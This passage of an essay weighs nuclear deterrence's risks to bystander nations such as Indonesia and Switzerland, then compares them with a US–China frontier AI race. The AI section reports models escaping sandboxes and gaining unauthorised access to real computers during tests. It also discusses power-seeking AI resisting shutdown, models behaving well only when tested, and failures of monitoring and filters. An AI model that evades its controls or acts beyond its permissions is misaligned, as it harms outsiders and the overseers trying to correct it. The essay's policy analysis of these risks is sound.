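West Germany is a harder case because it relied on NATO's nuclear weapons and hosted some of them. It shared in the threat to the Soviet Union, so the risk between the two was roughly reciprocal. Lackey (1985), in *Immoral Risks*, doubted that America's allies had really accepted the arrangement. Britain and France had built their own nuclear forces, and people there feared that the superpowers would fight a nuclear war on their territory over a quarrel that wasn't theirs. But Britain and France were not rejecting deterrence by building their own weapons. An ally can also withdraw, as France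 did from NATO's military command in 1966.

Indonesia put no comparable risk on anyone. Lackey applied Fletcher's test to countries in this position and added that the nuclear powers were working hard to keep the risk one-sided by stopping other states from getting the bomb. By Lackey's count, the five states practising deterrence in 1985 had 33 percent of the world's people, so two-thirds of humanity lived in countries without nuclear weapons. That two-thirds share has fallen to a little over half, mainly because India and Pakistan now have nuclear weapons.

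Taken literally, the test seems to have the absurd consequence that Indonesia could fix the problem by building its own bomb, which would make the risk reciprocal. Fletcher's principle of equal security rules out this remedy because it requires the greatest safety that everyone can have equally. If every country could ruin every other country's harvest, safety would be equal but much lower.

The superpowers might instead offer an excuse. Fletcher accepts two, compulsion and unavoidable ignorance. In one case of compulsion, a cab driver jumped out of his moving cab to escape a gunman, although pedestrians were nearby. The court excused him because nobody could fairly expect him to stay. Each superpower could likewise say that the other's missiles left it no choice.

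Compulsion excuses a moment of panic better than a weapons programme that lasts decades, and it excuses only what the danger required. By McNamara's reckoning, the United States had more than five times as many warheads on alert as deterrence needed. Ignorance is a fair excuse for the risk from soot before 1983, but not for the risk of lost trade, which the American government had described in print in 1975. Fletcher holds that even a valid excuse does not cancel the victim's claim, though it frees the person who caused the harm from paying. The victim might, for instance, deserve priority in a public insurance scheme.

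Slavny (2024), in *Nonreciprocity and the Moral Basis of Liability to Compensate*, finds no good moral reason for Fletcher's test and argues that it matters more how far each party could have avoided the risk and who benefits from the risky activity. Avoidability favours the bystander as strongly as reciprocity does, because the nuclear powers could have built smaller arsenals, while Indonesia could not have moved out of the way of the smoke. Defenders of deterrence have their best reply on the question of who benefits.

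### Does the attacker's own famine make the risk mutual?

Sagan argued that a nuclear attacker would starve from its own strike even if nobody fired back. In *Self-assured destruction* (2012), Robock and Toon thought this could still be true of the smaller American and Russian arsenals planned under New START. In *Asia Treads the Nuclear Path* (2017), Toon, Robock and colleagues extended the idea to every country with nuclear weapons.

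If that is right, American weapons put Americans and Indonesians in the same danger, but Indonesians pose no such danger to Americans. Similarly, a pilot who crashes into a house will probably die too, but the people in the house never put the pilot at risk.

The pilot also has more control over the danger than the people in the house, because the pilot decides whether to fly in bad weather. Similarly, Americans at least help choose the president who decides whether to launch, while Indonesians do not.

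Self-assured destruction gives bystanders some protection, because a leader who expects to starve after an attack has a reason to hold back. This works only if leaders believe they would starve. Toon and colleagues suspect that most nuclear states have chosen the size of their arsenals by how much they could destroy, without considering how many people would survive.

It may not even be true of every nuclear war. Toon and colleagues apply the idea to a war between India and Pakistan, but the crop losses they list are all in the United States and China. American maize production falls by 20 percent over the first five years, and Chinese winter wheat by 38 percent. In Xia and colleagues' later 27 Tg case, the change in weather barely affects India's food supply and improves Pakistan's. Both countries would suffer terribly from the bombs and the loss of trade. But if one attacked and the other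 could not retaliate, the attacker's harvest might hold up better than those of many countries that stayed out of the war.

### The peace that bystanders may have enjoyed

Defenders of deterrence say that it has prevented wars that would have hurt everyone. Joseph Nye, a Harvard political scientist who had worked on nuclear policy in the Carter administration, credits it in *Nuclear Ethics Revisited* (2023) with contributing to the longest period without war between great powers in four hundred years. He compares nuclear weapons to a crystal ball because they make the result of a great war obvious in advance. If the leaders of August 1914 had been able to see 1918, with tens of millions dead and four empires gone, they might not have gone to war.

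Bystanders have good reason to value the deterrence of great wars, because before 1945 such wars spread far beyond the countries that started them. The Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia, had no part in causing the Second World War, but the United Nations later estimated that about 4 million of its roughly 70 million people died from famine and forced labour under the Japanese occupation.

It is unclear how much deterrence contributed to the peace. Memories of two world wars, growing trade and the division of Europe into settled blocs probably helped too. The superpowers also kept fighting through other countries, sending weapons or troops to wars in Korea, Vietnam, Angola and Afghanistan that killed millions of people. Fear of a direct clash gave them a reason to compete in poorer countries instead, though deterrence did not cause all these wars.

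Nye accepts part of this. He writes that, other things being equal, the safer two countries feel from nuclear war, the greater the risk of conventional fighting. Toon and colleagues give the example of Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and soon afterwards sent forces into part of Kashmir, apparently believing, wrongly, that India would be too afraid to respond.

A nuclear power can also use deterrence to keep other countries from intervening when it invades a neighbor. In *The Myth of Just Nuclear Deterrence*, a reply to Nye, Rohlfing (2023) points out that Russia has used nuclear threats to keep NATO out of its war against Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons. Nye would answer that NATO's weapons have also kept Russia from attacking NATO. That may be true, but it doesn't help Ukraine, which is outside the alliance.

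During the Cold War, defenders of deterrence also credited it with preventing Soviet domination. McMahan (1986) observed that each side appealed to the fear that moved it most, with opponents of nuclear weapons describing the effects of a war and supporters describing the evils of Soviet communism. A non-aligned government could reasonably have weighed these fears differently from the American government. Tanzania, for example, might have had more to lose from a harvest lost to nuclear winter than from a Soviet victory in western Europe, which would have been a disaster for West Germans.

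### A break-even calculation

An example with invented figures, not estimates, shows how large the benefit of deterrence has to be. Suppose there is a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear war each year under deterrence, and such a war would kill half the people in a bystander country. Over 40 years, the chance of at least one nuclear war is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰, or about 18 percent. Suppose also that a conventional war between great powers would kill 1 percent of the country's people.

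The average yearly loss from nuclear war is 0.5 percent × 50 percent, or 0.25 percent of the population. Preventing one conventional war saves 1 percent of the population. Deterrence therefore benefits the country only if it cuts the yearly chance of conventional war by more than 25 percentage points. For instance, it would have to cut the chance from 30 percent to below 5 percent.

That is far more than deterrence can have achieved. The great powers fought two world wars between 1900 and 1945, a rate of about 4 percent a year. Even if deterrence had completely removed the danger of another, it would have cut the annual risk by only about 4 percentage points.

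Other assumptions give a different answer. In general:

cut needed = yearly chance of nuclear war × share of people it kills ÷ share a conventional war kills

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Share of people it kills | Share a conventional war kills | Cut needed (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 percent | 50 percent | 1 percent | 25 |
| 0.1 percent | 50 percent | 1 percent | 5 |
| 0.5 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent | 5 |
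| 0.5 percent | 5 percent | 1 percent | 2.5 |
| 0.1 percent | 50 percent | 5 percent | 1 |

If deterrence cuts the chance of conventional war by 4 percentage points, it fails badly in the top row, fails narrowly in the next two and passes in the last two. If it deserves credit for only half the peace, the cut is 2 points and it passes only in the bottom row. If the yearly chance of nuclear war were 2 percent and the other figures matched the top row, deterrence would have to cut the chance of conventional war by more than 100 points, which is impossible.

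The answer can also differ between countries. If severe nuclear winter has a 10 percent chance of following a nuclear war, the expected toll worked out earlier was about 5 percent of Indonesians and 46 percent of the Swiss. With the other figures as in the top row, the cut needed is about 2.5 points for Indonesia and 23 for Switzerland. The same arsenals could then make Indonesians safer on average while putting the Swiss in much greater danger.

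The least certain number is the yearly chance of nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and one in two. Spread over the roughly eighty years since 1945, the lower figure comes to about 0.4 percent a year from that crisis alone. Nye notes that Kennedy did not necessarily mean an all-out nuclear war. But *Reconsidering the Morality of Deterrence* (2012) concludes from the same crisis that governments cannot count on keeping central control of their nuclear forces when an attack seems imminent. Some risk of an accidental launch would remain in such a crisis no matter how careful governments were.

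Nye also objects to adding up yearly risks as if they were independent, like coin tosses. The near-war of 1962 frightened leaders on both sides, which made war less likely in 1963. If governments keep learning, the total risk can stay small forever. Nye quotes a calculation by the physicist Richard Garwin in which the chance of nuclear war is 1 percent in the first year and falls by a fifth every year after that, so the total for all time is only about 5 percent.

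If the risk starts at 0.5 percent and falls at the same steady rate, it adds up to about 2.5 percent. The bystander's expected loss over all time would be half of that, or 1.25 percent of its people. Deterrence would be worth it if it ever prevented slightly more than one conventional great-power war, which seems quite likely. So if Garwin's assumption holds, the defenders of deterrence have much the stronger case. But the risk has to keep falling, and there is little sign that it is, since no treaty limits American and Russian long-range weapons and the number of usable warheads is rising.

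### Compared with what?

The calculation so far assumes that nuclear war would be impossible without deterrence, which understates the risk of disarmament. States that had given up their weapons might rush to rebuild them during a crisis. If the yearly chance of nuclear war after disarmament were 0.3 percent, deterrence would add only 0.2 percentage points to it, and the cut needed in the top row would fall from 25 points to 10. If disarmament made nuclear war more likely than it is now, bystanders would gain from deterrence even if it never prevented a conventional war.

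Nye believes that disarmament by one side alone could make nuclear war more likely by emboldening an aggressor. Some Cold War campaigners said it was better to be "red than dead", meaning that communist rule was better than dying in a nuclear war. Nye warns that the West might have suffered both.

Lackey reached the opposite conclusion about the United States. If it kept its weapons, the worst likely outcome was a two-sided nuclear war, which Lackey estimated would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a one-sided attack, the worst likely outcome if it disarmed alone. Keeping the weapons would then save lives only if it cut the risk of nuclear war by a factor of more than fifteen, and Lackey did not believe it did. A reduction that large is not implausible, though, since a country with no way to hit back might well face a much greater risk of attack than one with thousands of missiles.

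Goodin thought that people on Nye's side gave up on safety too easily. Nye had belonged to a Harvard group that called living with nuclear weapons "our only hope". In *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, Goodin (1995) agreed that nobody should seek certainty where there is none, but saw no reason for "renouncing the quest for certainties even where they can reasonably be sought". Disarmament offers one such certainty, because a missile that no longer exists cannot go off by accident. But one country's disarmament would not remove the other eight arsenals, and Nye adds that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build the bomb.

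A bystander can ask for something less than disarmament, so it doesn't need to settle this argument. Its main fear is famine, which a small enough arsenal could not cause. Baum (2015) puts the limit at about 50 nuclear weapons worldwide. Shared equally among nine states, that would leave each with five or six, and none could be sure that any of its weapons would survive a surprise attack. This would be very hard to reconcile with deterrence as McNamara understood it. Baum therefore looks at other weapons that could deter without causing nuclear winter, including germs that do not spread from person to person, such as anthrax, and nuclear explosions designed to wreck electronics.

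Some of these alternatives are unattractive, and an international treaty bans germ weapons, but they show that the danger to bystanders is a by-product of nuclear deterrence. A threat to Soviet cities could restrain the Soviet government, but the risk to Indonesia's rice harvest added nothing to that threat. A nuclear power that could deter its rival equally well with less smoke would have no excuse for the extra danger to bystanders.

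Rendall (2021), in *Nuclear Deterrence*, accepts that nuclear weapons make major war less likely but concludes that relying on large arsenals is ethically indefensible, because most of the damage from a nuclear war would fall on people who were not fighting it. Among people alive today, most of the damage would fall on non-combatants only if severe nuclear winter is fairly likely, but Rendall's largest group of victims is future generations, who cannot take part in the war. The argument is strongest against arsenals of thousands of warheads, because showing that the world needs some deterrent does not establish that it needs 12,000 warheads.

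### Is a threat a harm?

Defenders of deterrence can say that a threat nobody carries out has hurt no one. No American or Russian missile has ever hit Indonesia, for example. The usual reply is that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. The best-known argument against that reply is in Kavka's *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987).

Gregory Kavka imagines a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, because its rival would find out about a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong, because it would kill millions of innocent people in the attacking country "and in other nations", and the fallout and smoke might even destroy the human race. But forming the intention is a separate act, and if it prevents the attack, nobody has to retaliate. Kavka concludes that when the stakes are high enough, it can be right to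 form an intention that it would be wrong to act on. However, a fully rational and good leader could not form it, because such a person cannot sincerely intend to do something they know is wrong.

In *Deterrence and Deontology*, McMahan thought that there were strong moral arguments against nuclear deterrence but agreed that the argument about wrongful intentions was not one of them. Bystanders can give up that argument too, because they object to the risk, not to anyone's intentions. Kavka's conditions help them, since they require the threat to do much more good than harm when everyone's interests count, including those of people in other nations, and to carry at most a small risk of ending in a terrible wrong. An 18 percent chance over 40 years is hard to call small. So for a bystander, Kavka's defence is no stronger than the break-even calculation.

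A related objection is that deterrence holds innocent people hostage. The international relations website E-IR attributes this objection to the philosopher Steven Lee and replies that living under a threat is very different from dying in an attack. Lee's objection, like the non-aligned leaders' hostage comparison in 1983, applies better to the superpowers' own citizens than to bystanders.

The theologian Paul Ramsey compared deterrence to tying babies to the bumpers of cars to make people drive carefully. Nye answers that the babies would be terrified, whereas most citizens today don't live in fear of nuclear war. That is true, but fear is only a small part of what is wrong with tying babies to bumpers, because some of them would die even if they slept through every journey.

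Lackey uses a thought experiment to show that a risk makes people worse off even before anything goes wrong. A dictator offers 100 prisoners a choice. Either he will draw one name from a hat and execute that person, or he will draw one of 100 numbers and execute everyone if it is 54. Each prisoner has a one percent chance of dying either way. The second plan will probably kill nobody, but no prisoner has a selfish reason to prefer it. A country that has survived the nuclear age so far may have been in the same position as prisoners who chose the second plan and lived because the dictator drew a number other than 54.

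### Did bystanders get their safety for nothing?

If deterrence does keep the peace, Indonesians have benefited from it for decades without paying for the weapons, and American taxpayers could fairly question their complaint about the risk. By Slavny's standard, a large benefit to the people at risk would weaken that complaint considerably.

Lackey dismissed one version of this argument, in which the United States makes the world safer by choosing not to start a preventive war. A state earns no credit for that restraint, just as a driver earns none for staying sober. But this doesn't answer the main version, in which the state actively prevents other people's wars, because doing that goes beyond its duty.

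A better answer for the bystander is that the nuclear powers built their arsenals for their own protection and would have built them even if Indonesia did not exist. Someone who benefits by accident from another person's project doesn't usually owe anything for it, particularly if they had no chance to refuse. Indonesia has also contributed something, because it gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and its people have carried part of the risk.

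### What is left of the complaint if deterrence works?

Bystanders often make three charges at once: that deterrence leaves them worse off, that nobody asked for their consent, and that they have received neither compensation nor a say in how the nuclear powers manage the danger. Some of these charges could be true even if others are false.

A country can't argue that deterrence does it net harm if deterrence makes it safer overall. On the figures above, Indonesia might have to give up this argument while Switzerland could still make it. If a government relies on this argument alone, its whole case depends on the yearly chance of nuclear war, which nobody can measure.

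Bystanders have not consented to this risk, even if deterrence makes them safer overall, but that cannot give each of them a veto. If Switzerland could order the nuclear powers to disarm, it might take away protection that Indonesia wanted to keep. Countries also routinely put smaller risks on their neighbours, for example by running nuclear power stations near a border, and they could do very little together or alone if every such risk needed everyone's permission. The leaders at Delhi were right that people had lost control over their own life and death, so the nuclear powers need a very good justification for imposing the risk, and they should listen to the people they endanger.

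The charge about compensation and voice holds up best. Even if deterrence is entirely justified, the nuclear powers are in the position of the captain in Minnesota, who was right to stay at the dock but whose side still had to pay for the damage. Defenders of deterrence may answer that peace is compensation enough. But the dock owner presumably made a living from visiting ships, and the court still made this ship's owners pay. An average benefit also doesn't help the people who starve if deterrence fails.

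The governments that owed compensation after a nuclear war could not provide it, because they would be in ruins and money would buy no food. Fletcher argues that some people may impose unusual risks on others if they make good any injury. If they know in advance that they cannot, they have to help those people beforehand. An obvious start would be to fund the emergency food research that Rivers and colleagues estimated would cost $30 million to $300 million, which would not weaken deterrence.

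The nuclear powers would also give up little by letting the countries at risk have a say. Nye holds that good moral reasoning needs procedures to protect impartiality, yet none of his ten principles for avoiding nuclear war mentions consulting those countries. When American officials decide that an arsenal built to protect Americans is also good for Indonesians, they are judging their own case, and Indonesians have no way to check that judgment even if it is right.

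## Does a United States–China AI race expose other countries in the same way?

A race between the United States and China to build frontier AI, the most capable AI systems, could do grave harm to countries that take no part in it. As with nuclear weapons, those countries would have little say in the risk. But the evidence is weaker than it is for nuclear winter, the danger can arise while companies are still developing a system, and countries outside the race benefit more from AI than they did from nuclear weapons.

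The most serious fears are about artificial superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly every mental task. Experts disagree about how soon anyone could build it and how hard it would be to control. Some of the harm could come from much less capable systems.

### Four routes to other countries

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop a powerful AI system. Katzke and Futerman (2024) explain in *The Manhattan Trap* how this might happen. A militarily useful superintelligence would probably pursue goals on its own. Its developers might specify those goals badly, or the system might learn slightly different ones in training. Power helps with almost any goal, so a capable enough system might seek it and resist being switched off. Distance would then protect nobody, so Indonesians would be in as much danger as Americans and Chinese.

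Criminals, terrorists or smaller states could also misuse AI that the racers had built, for instance to attack computer networks or make biological weapons. They might buy access to a model, download a publicly released one, or steal one. In a statement reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, says that the company has blocked possible attempts to misuse its models for biological weapons. Such safeguards can fail. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, reports that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its filters that it had not noticed earlier. An engineered epidemic would reach the racers too, but it would probably do the most damage in countries with few hospitals and no vaccine factories.

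A third possibility is that the race leads to war. A state falling behind might sabotage or bomb its rival's AI projects, and the rival might hit back. A large nuclear war would harm the two racers first, and other countries would then face soot and lost trade. China has far fewer nuclear warheads than Russia, but by Xia and colleagues' figures, 500 weapons used on cities could be enough to cause a worldwide famine. Even a war without nuclear weapons could spread. Katzke and Futerman list chip factories among the likely targets, and Taiwan has most of the advanced ones.

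Finally, the winner might gain lasting power over everyone else, which would leave the loser and the bystanders in much the same position. The winning country's citizens might do little better, because the few people who controlled the AI system could use it against their own courts, army and legislature. Nuclear weapons never gave one state this kind of power. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and although they brought it great influence, they did not stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in 1948.

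### What the companies and their reviewers have found

AI developers have already harmed outsiders in a small way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Claude had been told it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had connected it to the open internet.

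Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. It found the fourth, from January 2026, only in August, while gathering transcripts for an outside reviewer. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. The incidents suggest that a developer can harm strangers during testing and take months to notice. They are weak evidence that Claude wanted to escape, since it had been told that none of the targets were real.

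OpenAI, another leading American developer, has twice halted work on its strongest models. In August 2026 it paused some of its frontier training. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment in which developers run a model they don't yet trust. OpenAI's own explanation, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, mentions an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It also cites early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

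The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and lasted until 1 October. In November OpenAI described its new precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, has its strongest models keep testing the barriers, and requires a review before staff or customers can use a new model. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the system automatically stops a job if it detects that a model has reached the internet, and can cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. These are real improvements, but OpenAI made them after its barriers had failed, and the 35-second cutoff still depends on somebody noticing the problem and giving the order.

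In its much longer *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as "low", up from "very low" previously. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed that part of the report in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They called their review "relatively lightweight" because it relied entirely on Anthropic's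 internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

If the models are safe mainly because they are limited, it matters how fast those limits are disappearing. METR had much more access for its second study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. METR's companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), again found the risk of catastrophe low for the models of July 2026, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

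Much less is public about Chinese developers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of whether AI agents could escape human control inside the companies that build them, and it covered only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published risk tests of Chinese and foreign models in July 2025 and found that none had crossed its "red lines", but AI has improved a great deal since then.

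Chinese officials have criticised racing in general terms. Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned in Davos in January 2025 that disorderly competition between countries would become a "grey rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Chinese companies differ in their aims. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. But Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that influential people in China seem more likely than their American counterparts to doubt that today's language models can lead to it.

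### Why nobody has a climate model for AI

The climate models used to predict nuclear winter are based on physical laws that scientists have tested in many other ways, and rival teams can run their own versions, as Los Alamos and Livermore did. Researchers have no comparable laws for predicting how a more capable AI system will behave, and they have never observed a large-scale loss of control.

Anthropic's risk report is instead a chain of judgements. For example, the company concludes that severe, hidden misalignment across all situations is "very unlikely". It supports this with four weaker arguments, on different grounds, that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Four weak arguments can make a strong one only if they would not all fail for the same reason. A model that recognised tests and behaved well in them could undermine several of these arguments at once. Anthropic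 lists this among the limitations of its analysis, along with the possibility that abilities change suddenly as models get larger. Misalignment is also the best-developed part of the report, and *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a LessWrong forum post, points out that the parts on automated research and on chemical and biological weapons are less formal.

Some of the measurements are also becoming less useful. The ai.rud.is post notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research have saturated, meaning that models now score too high for the results to tell them apart. OpenAI would like developers to write safety cases, the structured arguments engineers use to show that an aircraft or reactor is safe enough. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company admits that such arguments are hard to make as rigorous for AI,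 because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

Climate and crop models estimate the effects of a nuclear war but cannot estimate its likelihood. Reviews of AI risk mostly assess how likely today's systems are to cause a catastrophe, and contain little about what would happen next in any particular country. The Swiss government can look up how many of its people would lack food at 47 Tg of soot. It has no such figure for a loss of control over AI, so even if it guessed the odds, it could not calculate expected deaths as it could for a nuclear war.

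Outsiders can also check less of the evidence about AI than they could about nuclear winter. Nuclear target lists are secret, but the physics of soot was always public, so Finland's government could read the published climate studies in 1989 and form its own view. Anthropic let METR see extensive private data but then removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

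### The two cases side by side

| | Nuclear arsenals | AI race |
|---|---|---|
| When the danger arises | Mainly in use, though tests also did harm | In development as well as in use |
| Evidence | Measured fallout, disputed models of soot and famine | Small real incidents, expert judgement about the worst cases |
| Who decides | Nine governments | Two main governments and several private companies |
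| Benefits to outsiders | Possibly fewer great wars | Useful products and research, possibly security |
| Outsiders' leverage | Protest, lawsuits, ports and bases | These, plus chips, data-centre sites, customers and regulation |

A powerful AI system might cause a disaster before anyone had decided to use it, perhaps during training, whereas a missile harms nobody unless someone launches it, deliberately or by mistake. The closest nuclear parallel is the Bikini test of 1954, which hurt Japanese fishermen and Marshall Islanders in peacetime. Non-aligned governments wanted the nuclear powers to promise never to attack them. A similar promise about AI would not protect anyone from a system that its developer could no longer control, so a bystander country would also need some assurance about how companies train and test their models.

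Governments own nuclear weapons, but private companies build most frontier AI. In some ways this makes the problem easier. A company can be sued, must obey the law wherever it does business, and can stop work without a treaty, as OpenAI did. But American companies also compete with each other, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would achieve little unless both governments enforced it at home. Safety measures also cost money. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing needed for OpenAI's safety monitoring at 20 percent during development, which gives rivals a reason to skip it.

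The biggest difference in AI's favour is that the people it puts at risk also benefit from it. Deterrence gave Indonesians, at best, the absence of a war. AI gives them translation, software and medical research, and many of them use it by choice. By Slavny's standard, sharing these gains weakens their complaint, but only about the kinds of AI that produce them. Katzke and Futerman argue that a treaty could forbid superintelligence projects and leave most civilian AI alone. If they are right, benefits such as translation don't justify the risk of superintelligence, because people could have them without it.

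Some outsiders also have more leverage now. The most advanced chips depend on machines from the Netherlands and factories in Taiwan, while no bystander in 1960 supplied anything the superpowers could not do without. Most countries lack such leverage, though middle powers are looking for ways to combine what they have. Indonesia, for example, has no frontier AI project that could endanger Americans, so by Fletcher's test the risk is nonreciprocal, as it was with nuclear weapons.

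### Does racing defeat itself?

In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence, AI that roughly matches people across most kinds of mental work. Katzke and Futerman think racing beyond that to superintelligence would be a trap. For the sake of argument, they accept the racers' assumptions that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over nuclear powers, and that governments understand this and want above all to survive.

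They argue that, on those assumptions, a state has to overcome three dangers in turn to win. The first is war, because a rival that expects to lose its nuclear deterrent has a strong reason to attack before the project is finished. Secrecy offers little help, because the rival can steal the research and keep up if its spies can get in, and has more reason to use force if they can't.

The second danger is losing control of the AI. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to develop new ways to control it and takes researchers away from that work. The last danger is that whoever controls the finished system could end democracy at home.

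AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, compares the race to superintelligence with the nuclear arms race, which brought the United States closer to destruction than it had ever been.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals are in a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, both get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table appears to list these last two figures in reverse order.)

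If the rival holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + 1 × (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better whenever *p* is above one in nine, so a government would need to be only about 11 percent confident that its rival will hold back.

The result depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. If it were 9, a government would need to be more than 50 percent confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If it were 11, racing would always be the better choice, however trustworthy the rival. People who want to race disagree mainly about this value, because they think victory would be worth a great deal and the dangers are manageable. Katzke and Futerman give good reasons to doubt this but can't disprove it, and a government that was overconfident about controlling AI would race anyway.

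They also show how a rational government could put everyone at risk. Suppose Washington thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of losing control of it, and that holding back carries a 20 percent chance that China builds it. If Washington considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, building looks safer because it carries half the risk of an equally bad outcome.

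A third country would get a different answer. Suppose a Chinese project also had a 10 percent chance of losing control. If America held back, the chance of anyone losing control would be 10 percent of 20 percent, or 2 percent. If America built, it would be 10 percent. A country that cared only about this danger would therefore face five times the risk if America built out of fear of China.

A country that also feared Chinese dominance might side with the United States. If it thought American dominance harmless, it would do so if it considered Chinese dominance at least about 45 percent as bad as a loss of control. Taiwan might well judge Chinese dominance that bad, while Brazil might see little difference between Chinese and American dominance. So bystanders have different interests in who wins, but they share an interest in avoiding a loss of control.

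An agreement to hold back would therefore help most of them. Katzke and Futerman think governments could verify it because the necessary data centres would be too large to hide, though they admit that more efficient methods or training spread over many sites would make verification harder. The remaining danger for third countries is that the two powers strike a bargain that suits only themselves. The Non-Proliferation Treaty similarly limited a real danger but left the strongest states in charge.

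### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that rivals could restrain each other by threatening to sabotage any attempt to build superintelligence alone. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They thought this was probably already the situation and that governments should make it more stable.

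Delaney breaks the argument into three steps and puts a rough probability on each. China would have to expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless (70 percent). It would then have to attack American projects hard enough to delay them by at least six months (60 percent). The United States would then have to back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent). Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

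The same figures give a 17 percent chance that China attacks and the United States does not back down (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4). That would not necessarily mean nuclear war, because American companies might move their work underground. But the possible attacks range from hacking and cutting cables to assassinations, missile strikes and nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere that would destroy electronics across the country, though Delaney considers the extreme ones much less likely. These are one researcher's estimates, and they treat the steps as largely independent.

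If sabotage slowed the race, there would be more time to solve the problem of controlling AI, which would benefit bystanders too. A threat to machines is also much better for everyone than a threat to cities. If sabotage failed, bystanders could face nuclear war and nuclear winter, the danger they already faced from the superpower arms race. They could also become targets. American companies are building large data centres in the United Arab Emirates, for instance, and a state that wanted to delay American AI might find those easier to attack than the ones in Texas.

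Deterrence by sabotage would also be harder to keep stable than nuclear deterrence. Everybody would recognise a nuclear strike, but AI improves gradually, and a country could keep adding computing power without taking any step that obviously justified an attack. Delaney answers that an unclear limit can still deter, as it does when Russian aircraft test NATO's borders, and that a country could begin with minor sabotage to show where its limits are. Both replies are reasonable, but they involve some trial and error between nuclear powers.

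One policy that would support MAIM could harm other countries even in peacetime. Delaney notes that MAIM's supporters might avoid the highest level of computer security, so that rivals could see into each other's projects and disrupt them without bombs. Weaker security could also make it easier to steal a dangerous model, which criminals could then use anywhere.

Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war, a future that the United States and China share, and a future that the United States dominates. Other countries would have to live with whichever came about, but they would have no say in any of them.

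### The case for the race and against the comparison

Many people in Washington think an American lead would protect other countries. They believe somebody will build superintelligence, and that it is better for a group of democracies to build it first and use their strength to keep authoritarian states from dominating everyone. A large lead would also let the leader slow down and work on safety, which a close race does not allow. Germany or Japan could reasonably want an American lead, much as they wanted American nuclear protection.

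Katzke and Futerman reply that China would tolerate an American project only if it thought it could still win, so the lead would be small. But on Delaney's figures the chance that China would launch serious attacks is 42 percent (0.7 × 0.6), so a large lead might well go unchallenged. The case for a lead is weaker on what happens afterwards, because nobody has found a way for a state with overwhelming power to bind itself. Other countries would be relying on the goodwill of American presidents they did not elect.

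Amodei makes a similar argument about companies. In what he calls a "race to the top", a careful company at the frontier shows that safety is possible and raises the standard for the whole industry. Anthropic gave METR access that few companies would have allowed ten years ago, which is some evidence for this. But staying at the frontier also speeds up the race. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) contrasts METR's finding with Amodei's calls to slow down.

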